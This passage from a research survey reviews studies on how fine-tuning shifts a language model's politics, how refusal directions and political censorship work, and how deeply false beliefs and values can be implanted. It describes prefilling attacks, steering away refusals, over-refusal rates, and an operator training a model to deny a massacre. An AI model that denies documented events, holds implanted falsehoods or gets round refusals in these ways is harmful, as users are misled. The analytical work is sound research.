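The workplace advice consisted of only 50 answers in the style of a human-resources consultant, which tend to trace individual complaints to systemic causes. Training on them used about 28,000 tokens and moved the model nearly as far left as the 200 left-leaning economics answers did. Training on 62 practical business and finance questions, with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers, shifted the model about three-quarters as far as the academic versions did. A company could easily assemble data like these without any political intention.

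The same thing happened with a model's attitude to evidence. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on accurate food-safety advice, on the same advice in the voice of a wellness magazine, and on pseudoscience. They then tested how firmly each model pushed back when users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as giving up chemotherapy. The original model scored 0.74 out of 1, the wellness-voiced model 0.58 and the pseudoscience model 0.10. The pseudoscience model also lost 16 points on GSM8K, a math benchmark, so its attitude to evidence was not all that had changed. When asked about Tiananmen Square, it suggested that the death toll might be only a few dozen. The question was one of a set meant to draw out such replies, but the answer means that an operator can get a model to play down a massacre without training it on any data about the massacre.

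Training on a narrow subject doesn't always shift a model's politics in the expected direction. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained Qwen2.5-32B to name favorite teams, using 98 examples from coastal states for one copy and 99 from the South for another. He expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. He then asked each to rate its agreement with nine political positions from 0 to 9. Both models' answers moved far from the original's. For example, the original almost always gave gay marriage a 9, while the trained models sometimes gave it a 1. But the two models changed in similar ways, becoming more supportive of both gun rights and abortion.

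Terry suggests that the models may have learned only to state opinions, which the original model usually declines to do, or may have become less coherent. When he asked them to explain their most unusual scores, some defended them, some said they had meant a different number and some wrote nonsense. Nine questions and one model per region are too few to tell which explanation is right. The results may differ from those for music because a team's name reveals much less about a speaker than a remark about filthy lyrics does.

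### What training adds to prompting

On new economics questions, prompting with five examples did nearly as well as fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples moved the score by −0.21, compared with −0.26 for fine-tuning, and left-leaning examples moved it by +0.17, compared with +0.24. On the ten other subjects, left-leaning examples in the prompt still moved the score by an average of +0.15, compared with +0.21 for fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples barely moved it (−0.01, compared with −0.21), and on criminal justice they moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the left.

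Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as a quick way to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will push a model. Their figures support this for left-leaning data but not for right-leaning data, where the preview would have led a developer to expect little change outside economics. The right-leaning case is the worse one to miss, because the model fine-tuned on that data gave extreme answers to 28% of the open questions.

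### How far to trust the numbers

Graham and colleagues presented their work at an ICML 2026 workshop, where review is usually less strict than at the main conference. Most of the results come from GPT-4.1, a closed model that outsiders can fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and GPT-4.1 also served as the judge. They trained one model per dataset, so the published intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

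Two tests without a judge support the main finding. On 159 questions that forced a choice between a left-coded and a right-coded option, the right-trained model chose the left-coded one 23% of the time, the balanced model 60% and the left-trained model 84%. On OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions, GPT-4.1's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' by 0.047 on the researchers' scale. Training on left-leaning economics raised this gap to 0.072, and training on right-leaning economics cut it to 0.008, nearly erasing the lean but not reversing it.

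The repeat on Gemma 3 12B, an open model, gave less consistent results. The shifts were −0.04 for right-leaning economics and +0.09 for left-leaning, and the balanced data moved the model further right (−0.06) than the right-leaning data did. The three came out in the expected order on the two-option test, so the inconsistency may come from the judge.

All of these results come from supervised fine-tuning. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, used preference training instead. They trained pairs of models on simulated feedback, with a 90% Democratic audience for one copy and a 90% Republican audience for the other, and repeated this five times for each of three model families. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies disagreed 41% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B.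 The average difference was in the expected political direction in every run. Some of the disagreement is noise, but probably not much. In a smaller experiment, two copies of a tiny Qwen model differed on only 3.8% of questions when both learned from the general population.

The team then left one area, such as economic policy, out of the training and tested the models on it. Qwen kept at least two-thirds of its political gap, and four-fifths or more with some prompt formats. Mistral's views carried over reliably only to economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS's views shifted in different directions depending on the issue and the prompt. Ideology therefore spreads to areas left out of training under preference training too, but how far depends heavily on the model.

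Some of the apparent spread from one topic to others may not be ideological. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), training on survey answers about one topic brought a model closer to human opinion on virtually every other topic. Part of that effect could come from the model learning how people distribute their answers over survey options, but this can't explain why left-leaning and right-leaning data push the same model in opposite directions.

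### Both directions work, with different side effects

The strong form of the critics' claim requires training to treat left and right alike, and it shifts the model almost equally far in either direction. After training on academic economics data, GPT-4.1's average shifts were −0.20 and +0.19. The original model scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on most measures, so it had about equal room to move either way.

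The side effects differ, though less than the most striking figure suggests. Extreme answers made up 28% of the right-leaning model's responses to open questions and 1% of the left-leaning model's. But those questions were about ethnic groups, immigrants, transgender people, gay marriage and women in leadership, where the extreme views that come to mind are mostly right-wing. Questions about billionaires, landlords and the police might well have reversed the result. On the sets of 85 questions, each model became more extreme on its own side by a similar amount, about 0.26 above the original model if the rerun is used for the right-leaning one.

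Other differences are harder to explain by the choice of questions. The right-leaning model's score on the hard-left set also rose, from 0.11 before training to 0.31, while the left-leaning model's score on the hard-right set rose much less. The judge scored extreme content in general, so the right-leaning model may have been attacking the left, or it may have become more willing to argue any position. Among the models trained on practical finance, pushback against dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.51 with right-leaning data but barely changed with left-leaning data (0.73). Nobody has explained that gap, and with one run each it could be chance.

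Mixing in ordinary data weakened the right-leaning model's shift more than the left-leaning model's. When Graham and colleagues added 200 generic helpful answers to each set of 200 economics answers, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still differed significantly on all ten subjects. The right-leaning model differed significantly on only two. They attribute this to GPT-4.1's initial left lean, which is also consistent with the failure of right-leaning prompts. Training against a model's existing lean can shift the model as far as training in the same direction, but it requires purer data.

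### Cheap to move, hard to aim

Suppose a company's owner wants a chatbot that is conservative on everything. Training it on two hundred conservative answers about economics will produce most of that slant, because the effect spreads to other subjects. The owner doesn't have to write any answers about crime, schools or medicine. Moderation filters won't catch the data, because each answer is the kind of thing a respectable economist might write. The weak form of the critics' claim looks even stronger here than in the arithmetic of reward margins, since a trainer doesn't have to instill each opinion separately.

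A second owner might want free-market economics, liberal views on immigration and no race science. Because of spread, the economics data also instill the opinions that usually accompany free-market views, and the owner has to train out the unwanted ones. How many corrective answers this takes is unknown. The experiments on cultural values by Dierking and colleagues left open whether unusual combinations of views are harder to teach than familiar ones, and the results on spread suggest that they are. A state with a detailed official line is closer to this second owner, because such lines rarely match the outlook of any type of person in the pretraining text.

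The evidence better supports the first reading for a model's average lean and the second for particular answers. Some ways to limit extreme answers take little effort. Rewriting the right-leaning answers in an assistant's tone kept about two-thirds of the shift and cut extreme answers to open questions from 28% to 2%. But it did not change the score on the hard-right set, so a user who pushed could still draw out extreme views. Freezing the shared political neurons only partly limits the spread, and mixing in generic data weakens the intended lean along with the unintended effects.

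A trainer also can't tell in advance what will spread. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, a 2025 study led by Jan Betley, found that a model trained to use nineteenth-century bird names began to behave as if it lived in that century. The study offers no general theory of which broad changes a narrow dataset will cause. The only safeguard is to test afterwards, and testers can find only the changes they think to look for. Graham and colleagues chose their subjects by hand, and they acknowledge that their measure of breadth would miss a shift on any subject they left out.

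## Is refusal a single mechanism that can be aimed at any topic?

Refusing looks simpler than changing political outlook, which requires a model to answer differently on many subjects. To refuse, the model only has to recognize a kind of question and decline it. Ball and Hackemann's claim that one technique serves for both bombs and history depends on refusal being this simple. If the model does use the same mechanism for both, training it to refuse weapons requests also builds most of what a censor needs, and the operator hiding the massacre only has to connect that mechanism to a new topic.

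### One direction in thirteen models

The best-known evidence for a single mechanism comes from a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues. They subtracted a model's average activations on a set of harmless instructions from its average activations on a small set of harmful ones. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, refusal depended on a single direction found this way. According to a summary in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), suppressing the direction made models refuse harmful instructions less often, and strengthening it could make them refuse harmless ones.

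Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, measured the second effect in eight small safety-trained models, using a related method that gives more weight to prompts the model refuses more firmly. Before steering, the models refused 1 to 3% of ordinary harmless instructions. When steered towards refusal, six of the eight refused at least 93%, and the other two refused 47% and 69%. A model can therefore refuse even when the topic isn't dangerous.

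### Many directions, one effect

The harmful instructions in the 2024 study all concerned safety, but models also decline for other reasons. A question may leave out essential information, ask for something the model can't do, or treat the model as a person with a body. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Typical pairs in Gemma scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the directions for refusals over missing information.

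Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together until the models refused almost everything. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification. When the researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the directions into features, they found a core set shared by many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to particular styles.

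Suppression was more selective. Removing the safety direction made refusals on safety grounds collapse, but the models still refused about 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes refusal as a cone, which is the set of all mixtures of several basic directions with no negative weights. Moving along any of them strengthens refusal. Both studies suggest that the 2024 account was too simple, and that suppressing one direction doesn't necessarily stop every kind of refusal.

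### Recognizing a question and declining it

A refusal also needs a trigger. Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from their own refusal, a result that Frank (2026) cites in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*. Training might therefore link a topic directly to refusal. This matters for censorship because a question about a massacre isn't dangerous, and if refusal always depended on a judgement of harm, the censor would first have to teach the model that such questions are harmful.

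Frank looked for the trigger with linear probes, using 24 questions on six subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, each paired with a matched control question. In eight open models, a probe fitted on five subjects distinguished sensitive questions from controls on the sixth with 94 to 100% accuracy at each model's best layer. One of the models was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, so a model doesn't need a Chinese developer to represent which questions are sensitive. Testing on an unseen subject is essential because a probe with thousands of dimensions could perfectly separate 48 prompts even if they were labeled at random.

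Recognizing the topic doesn't make a model refuse. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, also represented political sensitivity but refused none of the political questions in English and 6% in Chinese. Frank left Yi out of the primary results because of data quality problems. On this account, a model learns to recognize the topic in pretraining and how to respond to it in post-training.

That response can depend on language. GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed answers to all 32 sensitive questions in a second set when Frank asked in English, but it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong when asked in Chinese. The model could use the same refusal direction in both and have learned to connect these topics to it only in Chinese, so this doesn't show that refusal itself works differently in the two languages.

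In *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Frank traced the connection to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B, one head in the middle layers appeared to start a signal towards refusal, and later heads strengthened it. The middle-layer head does not control refusal on its own. Disabling it in Phi-4-mini left all 30 test refusals in place, and intervening on 26 heads still left 18.

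### Political and dangerous questions in the same model

If censorship and safety shared one mechanism, their directions might coincide. Frank compared the two directions in five models, using 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find the safety direction. Their cosine similarity was close to zero at every depth in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini, Yi-1.5-9B and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In GLM-4-9B it reached 0.93 in the early layers, but only 0.16 when Frank used a broader set of political questions. The measurement is very sensitive to the choice of prompts. Yi's similarity was 0.83 in an earlier estimate with eight safety pairs, and 0.06 with the larger set.

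Even a reliable finding of zero similarity between the two directions would not settle whether refusal is a single mechanism. Both directions come from comparing kinds of prompts, so they may mostly reflect the prompts' topics. A model can represent two topics differently and still refuse both through the same mechanism later in its computation.

A better test is to suppress one direction and see whether the other kind of refusal changes, but the results are hard to interpret. In three of the models, people classified 32 answers to political questions under each condition. They judged 15 answers accurate before any intervention, 17 after Frank suppressed the political direction and 14 after he suppressed the safety direction. These differences are too small to show much. When Frank suppressed the safety direction in Qwen3-8B, 35% of the 48 answers were still refusals, 23% were evasions and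 none was accurate. Frank's discussion nevertheless states that this removed political censorship, which would suggest that the two kinds of refusal share a step.

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, report cleaner separation in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. They removed nearly all its refusals on sensitive political topics while it kept refusing harmful requests, and they could also add refusals on chosen topics. Their method searches for the setting that changes other answers least, so the result shows that political refusals can be separated from safety refusals, but the model may not separate them by itself.

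The clearest difference within a single model is in its behavior. Cyberey and Evans gave three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 513 harmful prompts and 1,455 prompts likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party. These models normally write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers counted how often the models refused and how often they skipped the reasoning, which the researchers call "thought suppression". The shares of refusals below are calculated from their counts.

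| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Share of those refusals with no reasoning | Political prompts refused | Share of those refusals with no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 7% | 15% | 25% | 99% |
| 7B | 23% | 19% | 32% | 97% |
| 32B | 26% | 10% | 44% | 95% |

The models usually reasoned before refusing a dangerous request and almost never did so before refusing a political one. The refusal rates aren't a fair comparison, partly because one source of the political prompts chose them because an older Qwen model had refused them. That selection doesn't explain the gap in reasoning. A likelier explanation is that the training data taught the two kinds of refusal differently, for example by including reasoning about guidelines in the examples of harmful requests but not in the political ones. If so, the difference comes from the developer's training method, and another developer could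 have trained both kinds of refusal the same way.

### Borrowing an existing refusal

Suppose the operator hiding the massacre starts from an assistant that already refuses weapons requests. The assistant gives refusal some probability on almost any question, and for most of Cyberey and Evans's eight models that was about 1% on ordinary instructions. If a question about the massacre also starts at 1%, the formula for the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ gives a reward margin of

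$$m = 0.1\,(\text{logit}\,0.95 - \text{logit}\,0.01) \approx 0.75$$

to make the model decline 95% of the time. About 68% of comparisons would have to favor refusing. In the earlier illustration, the weapons refusal needed 59% and the denial 84%. Teaching a model to say nothing about the massacre should therefore cost much less than teaching it to deny the event, and an operator can expect the same discount on nearly any topic. This is the best argument that refusal is content-agnostic, at least approximately, even if lying isn't.

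The same shared machinery can make a new refusal hard to confine to its topic. Ordinary safety training already makes models refuse some safe requests. On the XSTest benchmark's safe questions, which superficially resemble unsafe ones, Cyberey and Evans's models refused between 2% and 39% before any intervention. A model trained to refuse weapons requests might decline to tell a museum how to store an old grenade. In the operator's case, the refusal could spread from the massacre to the general's biography or to massacres in other countries, and users would notice that the model had become less useful.

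Some political refusals are quite precisely targeted. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models on requests that were identical except for the setting. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China than when it was a foreign or fictional country. They also refused requests to organize people more often than requests that only involved criticism, even when the organizing was peaceful and supported the government. But they refused some mild criticism unrelated to organizing too, although the models could tell criticism and organizing apart.

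Liu, Yu and colleagues give a reason for this excess that doesn't depend on the model's internals. A developer answers to the regulator for any prohibited content its model produces, and usually faces milder consequences for refusing too much. So over-refusal may be a commercial decision as well as a side effect of a shared mechanism. Overall refusal rates can't distinguish these explanations, or even distinguish caution from censorship. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), for instance, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of those critical of China, a gap that an overall rate would hide.

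If refusals on every topic share one mechanism, a user who gets past the refusal on the massacre may also get past the refusal on weapons. A dissident's jailbreak could then help a bomb-maker, and a censor could defend strict controls on safety grounds. The results in which safety refusals failed together support this worry. The experiments that removed political refusals but left safety refusals intact count against it, and they suggest that the link depends on how the model learned each refusal.

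These interventions all act on models that have already been trained. Training itself might tie refusal to a narrower topic than steering can, because steering pushes the model the same way on every prompt, while training can use contrasting examples, such as questions about the massacre that the model must decline and questions about other massacres that it must answer. Researchers could test this by comparing how the model's other refusals change after the operator's run that teaches only silence about the massacre and after the weapons training.

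### Silence, ignorance and belief

A model that won't discuss the Tiananmen massacre may still have information about it. One DeepSeek-distilled model declined to discuss Tiananmen, but listed reasons why the subject is taboo after Cyberey and Evans steered it away from skipping its reasoning. GLM-Z1 clearly had the same information available in Chinese that it had given in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that 11.1% of DeepSeek's valid answers to politically sensitive prompts contained none of the topic's keywords, even though those keywords appeared in the reasoning before the answer.

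A model that doesn't know an answer can be mistaken for one that refuses to give it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that some of the responses it counted as refusals came from models that said they didn't know the political figure in question. Conversely, a wrong answer after an intervention to suppress censorship doesn't prove that the model never had the knowledge. When Frank suppressed the political direction in Qwen3-8B, 39% of the answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen. Frank concludes that this model stores facts about the events and their political sensitivity close together, so the intervention damaged both.

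In the running example, there are four possibilities that a single direct question would not reliably distinguish.

| State of the model | Asked directly about the massacre | Asked for a timeline of the decade | With the trained response suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Declines | May include it | Describes it accurately |
| Ignorance | Admits not knowing, or invents something | Leaves it out | Still can't describe it |
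| Insincere denial | Denies it | May include it | Describes it accurately |
| False belief | Denies it | Leaves it out and explains the sanctions another way | Still denies it |

An operator who wants a model to refuse weapons questions only needs it to withhold information, even if it learned that information in pretraining. Censorship by refusal works the same way. A model can consistently decline to discuss a massacre without contradicting the pretraining text that describes it. This makes refusal easier to teach than a false account, but it may not satisfy the censor, because users can infer that something is being hidden and look elsewhere. An operator who wants users to believe the official account of the massacre needs the model to assert it, as newer Qwen models increasingly do on questions that older ones refused.

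## How can one tell how deeply a target has been instilled?

A direct question can't distinguish an insincere denial of the massacre from a false belief, so researchers look for further evidence of how deeply a target has been instilled. Roughly from least to most demanding, they check whether the behavior continues past the opening words of an answer, appears in contexts far from the training examples, persists when challenged, survives later training, and is consistent with the model's internal activity.

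### Past the opening words

A model can learn to refuse by changing little more than how its answers begin. Once an answer starts with "I can't help with", even a base model will usually finish the refusal, because such sentences end that way in the text it learned from. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found this pattern in the safety training of Llama 2 and Gemma and linked it to several kinds of attack. The simplest is prefilling, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. If an operator trains a model to hide a massacre but changes only the opening words of its answers, a user who can begin the answer with "That morning the soldiers" may get the rest.

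Later work suggests that the shallowness comes from the training recipe, not from refusal itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training had suppressed each token in 200 unsafe answers, up to position 128. After standard DPO, suppression between positions 20 and 100 averaged 3.3 on the study's scale. With staged training instead, it averaged 9.0 across three models, and the models resisted prefilling better.

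A model with a shallow refusal can also keep writing a harmful answer while its activations still show that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and read the activations there. The further into a harmful answer these tokens came, the more clearly a linear classifier could recognize the harm. Activations at the answer's ordinary words gave a much weaker signal.

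### Far from the training examples

Some of the most detailed tests of depth concern facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) define belief depth as how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, and sorted them into four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | What the claim contradicts | Example |
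|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | Nothing in the training text, which ends before the event | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Before cutoff | Reports of a recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Technical knowledge | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

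A denial of a thoroughly documented massacre would belong near the bottom of this table.

For each claim, the team wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true, then tried three ways of implanting it. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts and the team kept the best. For direct weight editing, they split the description into single statements and used AlphaEdit, which overwrites the link between a subject and a fact in the model's parameters. For SDF, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost around $80 per claim.

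To test generality, they asked questions that never mention the claim but whose answers depend on whether it is true. For one false claim, that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven or describe a commercial bakery's safety rules. They also asked for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unknown quantities. One example is a bakery's yearly budget for oven maintenance, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. For the massacre, a tester might ask how many families in the city lost a relative that year. Claude judged whether each answer fitted the truth or the false claim, and the team dropped ambiguous answers.

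Prompting and SDF passed, but weight editing failed. The prompted and SDF models used the false claims in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from them. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Both kinds of model did much worse on practical tasks with the egregious claims. The edited models often picked up one consequence of a claim and missed the others. High scores on the after-cutoff claims are weaker evidence, because the unmodified model already leaned towards many of them. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, and the false version was usually that nothing had happened.

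A model trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but far worse on more distant questions that tested generality. Testing only with direct questions would not reveal the difference.

Trained behavior also carries over to distant contexts, but less predictably. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning at OpenAI with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model beat a baseline trained with the same amount of compute on 44 of 53 outside tests. When the 5% covered only health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same kind of conversations produced no significant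 gain on a representative set of ten tests, so the improvement came from what the team rewarded.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) reports weaker results with an invented code of conduct. The study used midtraining, which is SDF on a base model before post-training. The documents described clerks who assign crews to trading voyages under a charter of seven clauses, none of which mentions cost. Later fine-tuning gave examples of only five clauses. GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion parameters, then followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy midtrained on unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the documents described those two clauses instead of giving worked examples of them.

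The difference could arise because human writing connects a party's opinions to one another, which may help them spread, while nothing in the pretraining text links the clauses of a fictional charter.

### Under challenge

A model might use a false claim in every context and still drop it at the first objection. Slocum and colleagues applied three kinds of pressure. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, asked it to find the error in a passage that assumed the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions.

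Prompted models often abandoned the claims, while SDF models mostly held on to all but some of the egregious ones. Telling the SDF models about the false training lowered their scores only slightly. In debate, they often tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented world. The team also checked whether such models might be pretending. The unmodified model, when told to pretend that a claim was true, did well on plain questions, but its score fell sharply once it was asked to scrutinize its own reasoning. The SDF models behaved differently, which is decent evidence that they weren't pretending.

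The team used SDF on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, with six of the claims and varied how long it reasoned, up to 1,200 tokens. Reasoning length had a negligible effect on how often the model endorsed the claims. In one case its reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F. The model rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found a case in which the distant-context tests and the challenge tests gave different results. They wanted one model that would believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt, so that researchers need not train a new model for every claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, each document preceded by its claim in the tag. They then tested it on claims it had never seen and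 counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training claims and 0.86 with 10,000.

On causal questions and Fermi estimates, this prompt-conditioned model did nearly as well as models given SDF on a single claim, except on after-cutoff claims. It abandoned its claims more often than the single-claim models did when the user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. However, SDF damaged the single-claim models' ability to tell real people, places and things from invented ones, while the prompt-conditioned model kept most of that ability. Prompt conditioning also worked less well in a larger model. Qwen3.6-27B acted on the tagged claims about 90% of the time after training on 1,000 or 4,000 of them,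 but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

Resistance to argument is an imperfect measure of depth. In these tests the challenger was right, and a careful person would also concede to good evidence. Language models also sometimes give up true claims when a user insists. It is more useful to compare how firmly a model defends the target with how firmly it defends something it learned in pretraining, since belief depth means similarity to pretrained knowledge.

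### After more training

Later training is a harder test because it changes the parameters that hold the target. Three studies from 2026 reached conflicting results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) used documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had reported that stories about well-behaved AIs make a model behave better and stories about badly behaved ones make it worse. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on the stories about well-behaved AIs, another on the stories about badly behaved ones and a third on neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

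Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 examples in which following the charter also meant choosing the cheapest crew. They then repeated the run with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favor profit over the charter. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their beneficially trained model on bad medical advice and did the same to a copy that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

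| Study | What the researchers instilled | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Good or bad AI conduct, from 340 million tokens of documents each | Reasoning training unrelated to the target | A small gap on questions close to the documents, and no consistent gap in chat or agent tasks |
| Baines and colleagues | Obedience to the charter, from 190 million tokens of documents | Fine-tuning with 2% of examples favoring profit | 13% charter choices, compared with 90% without those examples |
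| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Beneficial traits, from 5% of reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on bad medical advice | A fall of 0.08 on a misalignment test, compared with 0.36 for the copy without reinforcement learning |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because training that directly opposed a target overrode it in both Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment and the charter experiment. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model kept its conduct mainly on subjects that the harmful data didn't cover. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, its score fell by 0.31, almost as much as the comparison copy's 0.35. The beneficial training seems to have limited the spread of the damage to other subjects, but even that is uncertain because the comparison copy had gone through no reinforcement learning at all. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement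 learning might have had the same protective effect.

More oddly, Korbak and colleagues found that in chat tests, both the good and the bad stories left the model at least as well behaved as a copy that had read neither, and on one test the bad stories helped more. They suggest that reading about AI misconduct of any kind may make the subject more salient to a model, which then learns good conduct more readily. If so, the documents taught the model what alignment is about, but not whether to behave well.

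The training method used after midtraining also matters. When Baines and colleagues replaced SFT with GRPO in a Gemma 4 model that answered without reasoning first, the advantage from the charter documents shrank from 34 points to 8, and the trained models came to prefer the cheapest crew. In a version that did reason, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word before choosing a crew based on price.

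Their experiment also bears on whether all targets can be instilled equally well. They trained another copy on documents describing clerks who maximize profit, and that copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. After 164 examples favoring the charter, the figure fell to 46%. The charter's figure fell further, from 90% to 13%, with the same amounts of training, so the profit motive held better. Baines and colleagues note that pretraining may already make models lean towards profit, which would fit the earlier evidence that targets near a model's starting position are easier to instill. They trained only one model in most conditions, though, and the test was a simple invented game.

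Milder later training leaves more of the target behavior intact. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) further trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on harmless data, one with midtraining before its fine-tuning and one without. The midtrained version kept its target behavior better, although this was a single run. Whoever controls the later training can also protect the target. After the chemistry training described in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, jailbreaks worked far more often, but mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry examples brought the jailbreak success rate back to about 2%.

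### What the activations show

The most demanding criterion is that the model's internal activity should match what it says. Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect truth on 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to statements of each implanted claim and of the fact it replaced. After SDF, and also after prompting, the probe mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. The exceptions were the most egregious claims.

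That test is fairly easy to pass, because a false claim can look more like a truth than a falsehood and still differ consistently from real knowledge. The team implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 subjects they had left alone, and trained new probes to catch the implanted falsehoods. They fitted each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the false claims, whichever method had implanted them. They missed the most plausible ones implanted by SDF, which were all the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff claims, so by this test no direction in the model's activity separated those falsehoods from real knowledge.

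The probes' successes are harder to interpret. When the team analyzed one probe with a sparse autoencoder, they found that it partly tracked whether a statement resembled a hypothetical scenario or sounded unusual. Their synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. A probe may therefore detect the style of the training documents, and a model can represent a claim unusually without disbelieving it. Including true implanted claims in the probe's training data partly controls for this. Without them, the probes caught more of the before-cutoff claims but still missed every after-cutoff one.

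Sutradhar and Roger read activations differently, using a Jacobian lens, a fitted map that translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words it points towards. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" came up. When the original model processed a false claim from the tag, those words came up far more than usual. In the prompt-conditioned model, they came up about as little as they did for true claims. This suggests that the prompt-conditioned model believes the false claims, though push-back in conversation shows that the belief is weak.

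This kind of evidence becomes weaker once someone trains the model to pass the test. In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the claim and never mentioning the tag, even in its written reasoning. Belief scores rose, but this training had optimized their main measure of belief, and they warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag. A censor who trains a model to pass a belief test would have the same reason to doubt the result.

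### From facts to values

Most operators want to instill conduct or values as well as facts, and not all the tests for facts work for these. A truth probe, for example, has to be fitted on statements known to be true or false, and no such labels exist for whether a clerk should put fairness ahead of profit. Slocum and colleagues list normative beliefs among the cases their work leaves open. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) has since applied SDF to beliefs about values, but it does not extend the test for belief to them.

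Tests of behavior are easier to apply to values than tests that challenge the model. One can check whether a value holds past the opening words of a response, appears in new situations and survives further training. Challenges need adapting, because telling a model that its training included something false has a clear meaning for an oven temperature but much less for a commitment to fairness, which people revise through argument without having made a factual mistake.

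One way to measure how deeply a value has been instilled, without needing a correct answer, is to raise the price of acting on it. Baines and colleagues varied how much more the charter's crew cost than the cheapest one. The model whose fine-tuning examples never set the charter against profit kept choosing the charter's crew as the premium rose, while the model with the 164 contrary examples chose it less and less. The rate of decline shows how much a model will give up for the value.

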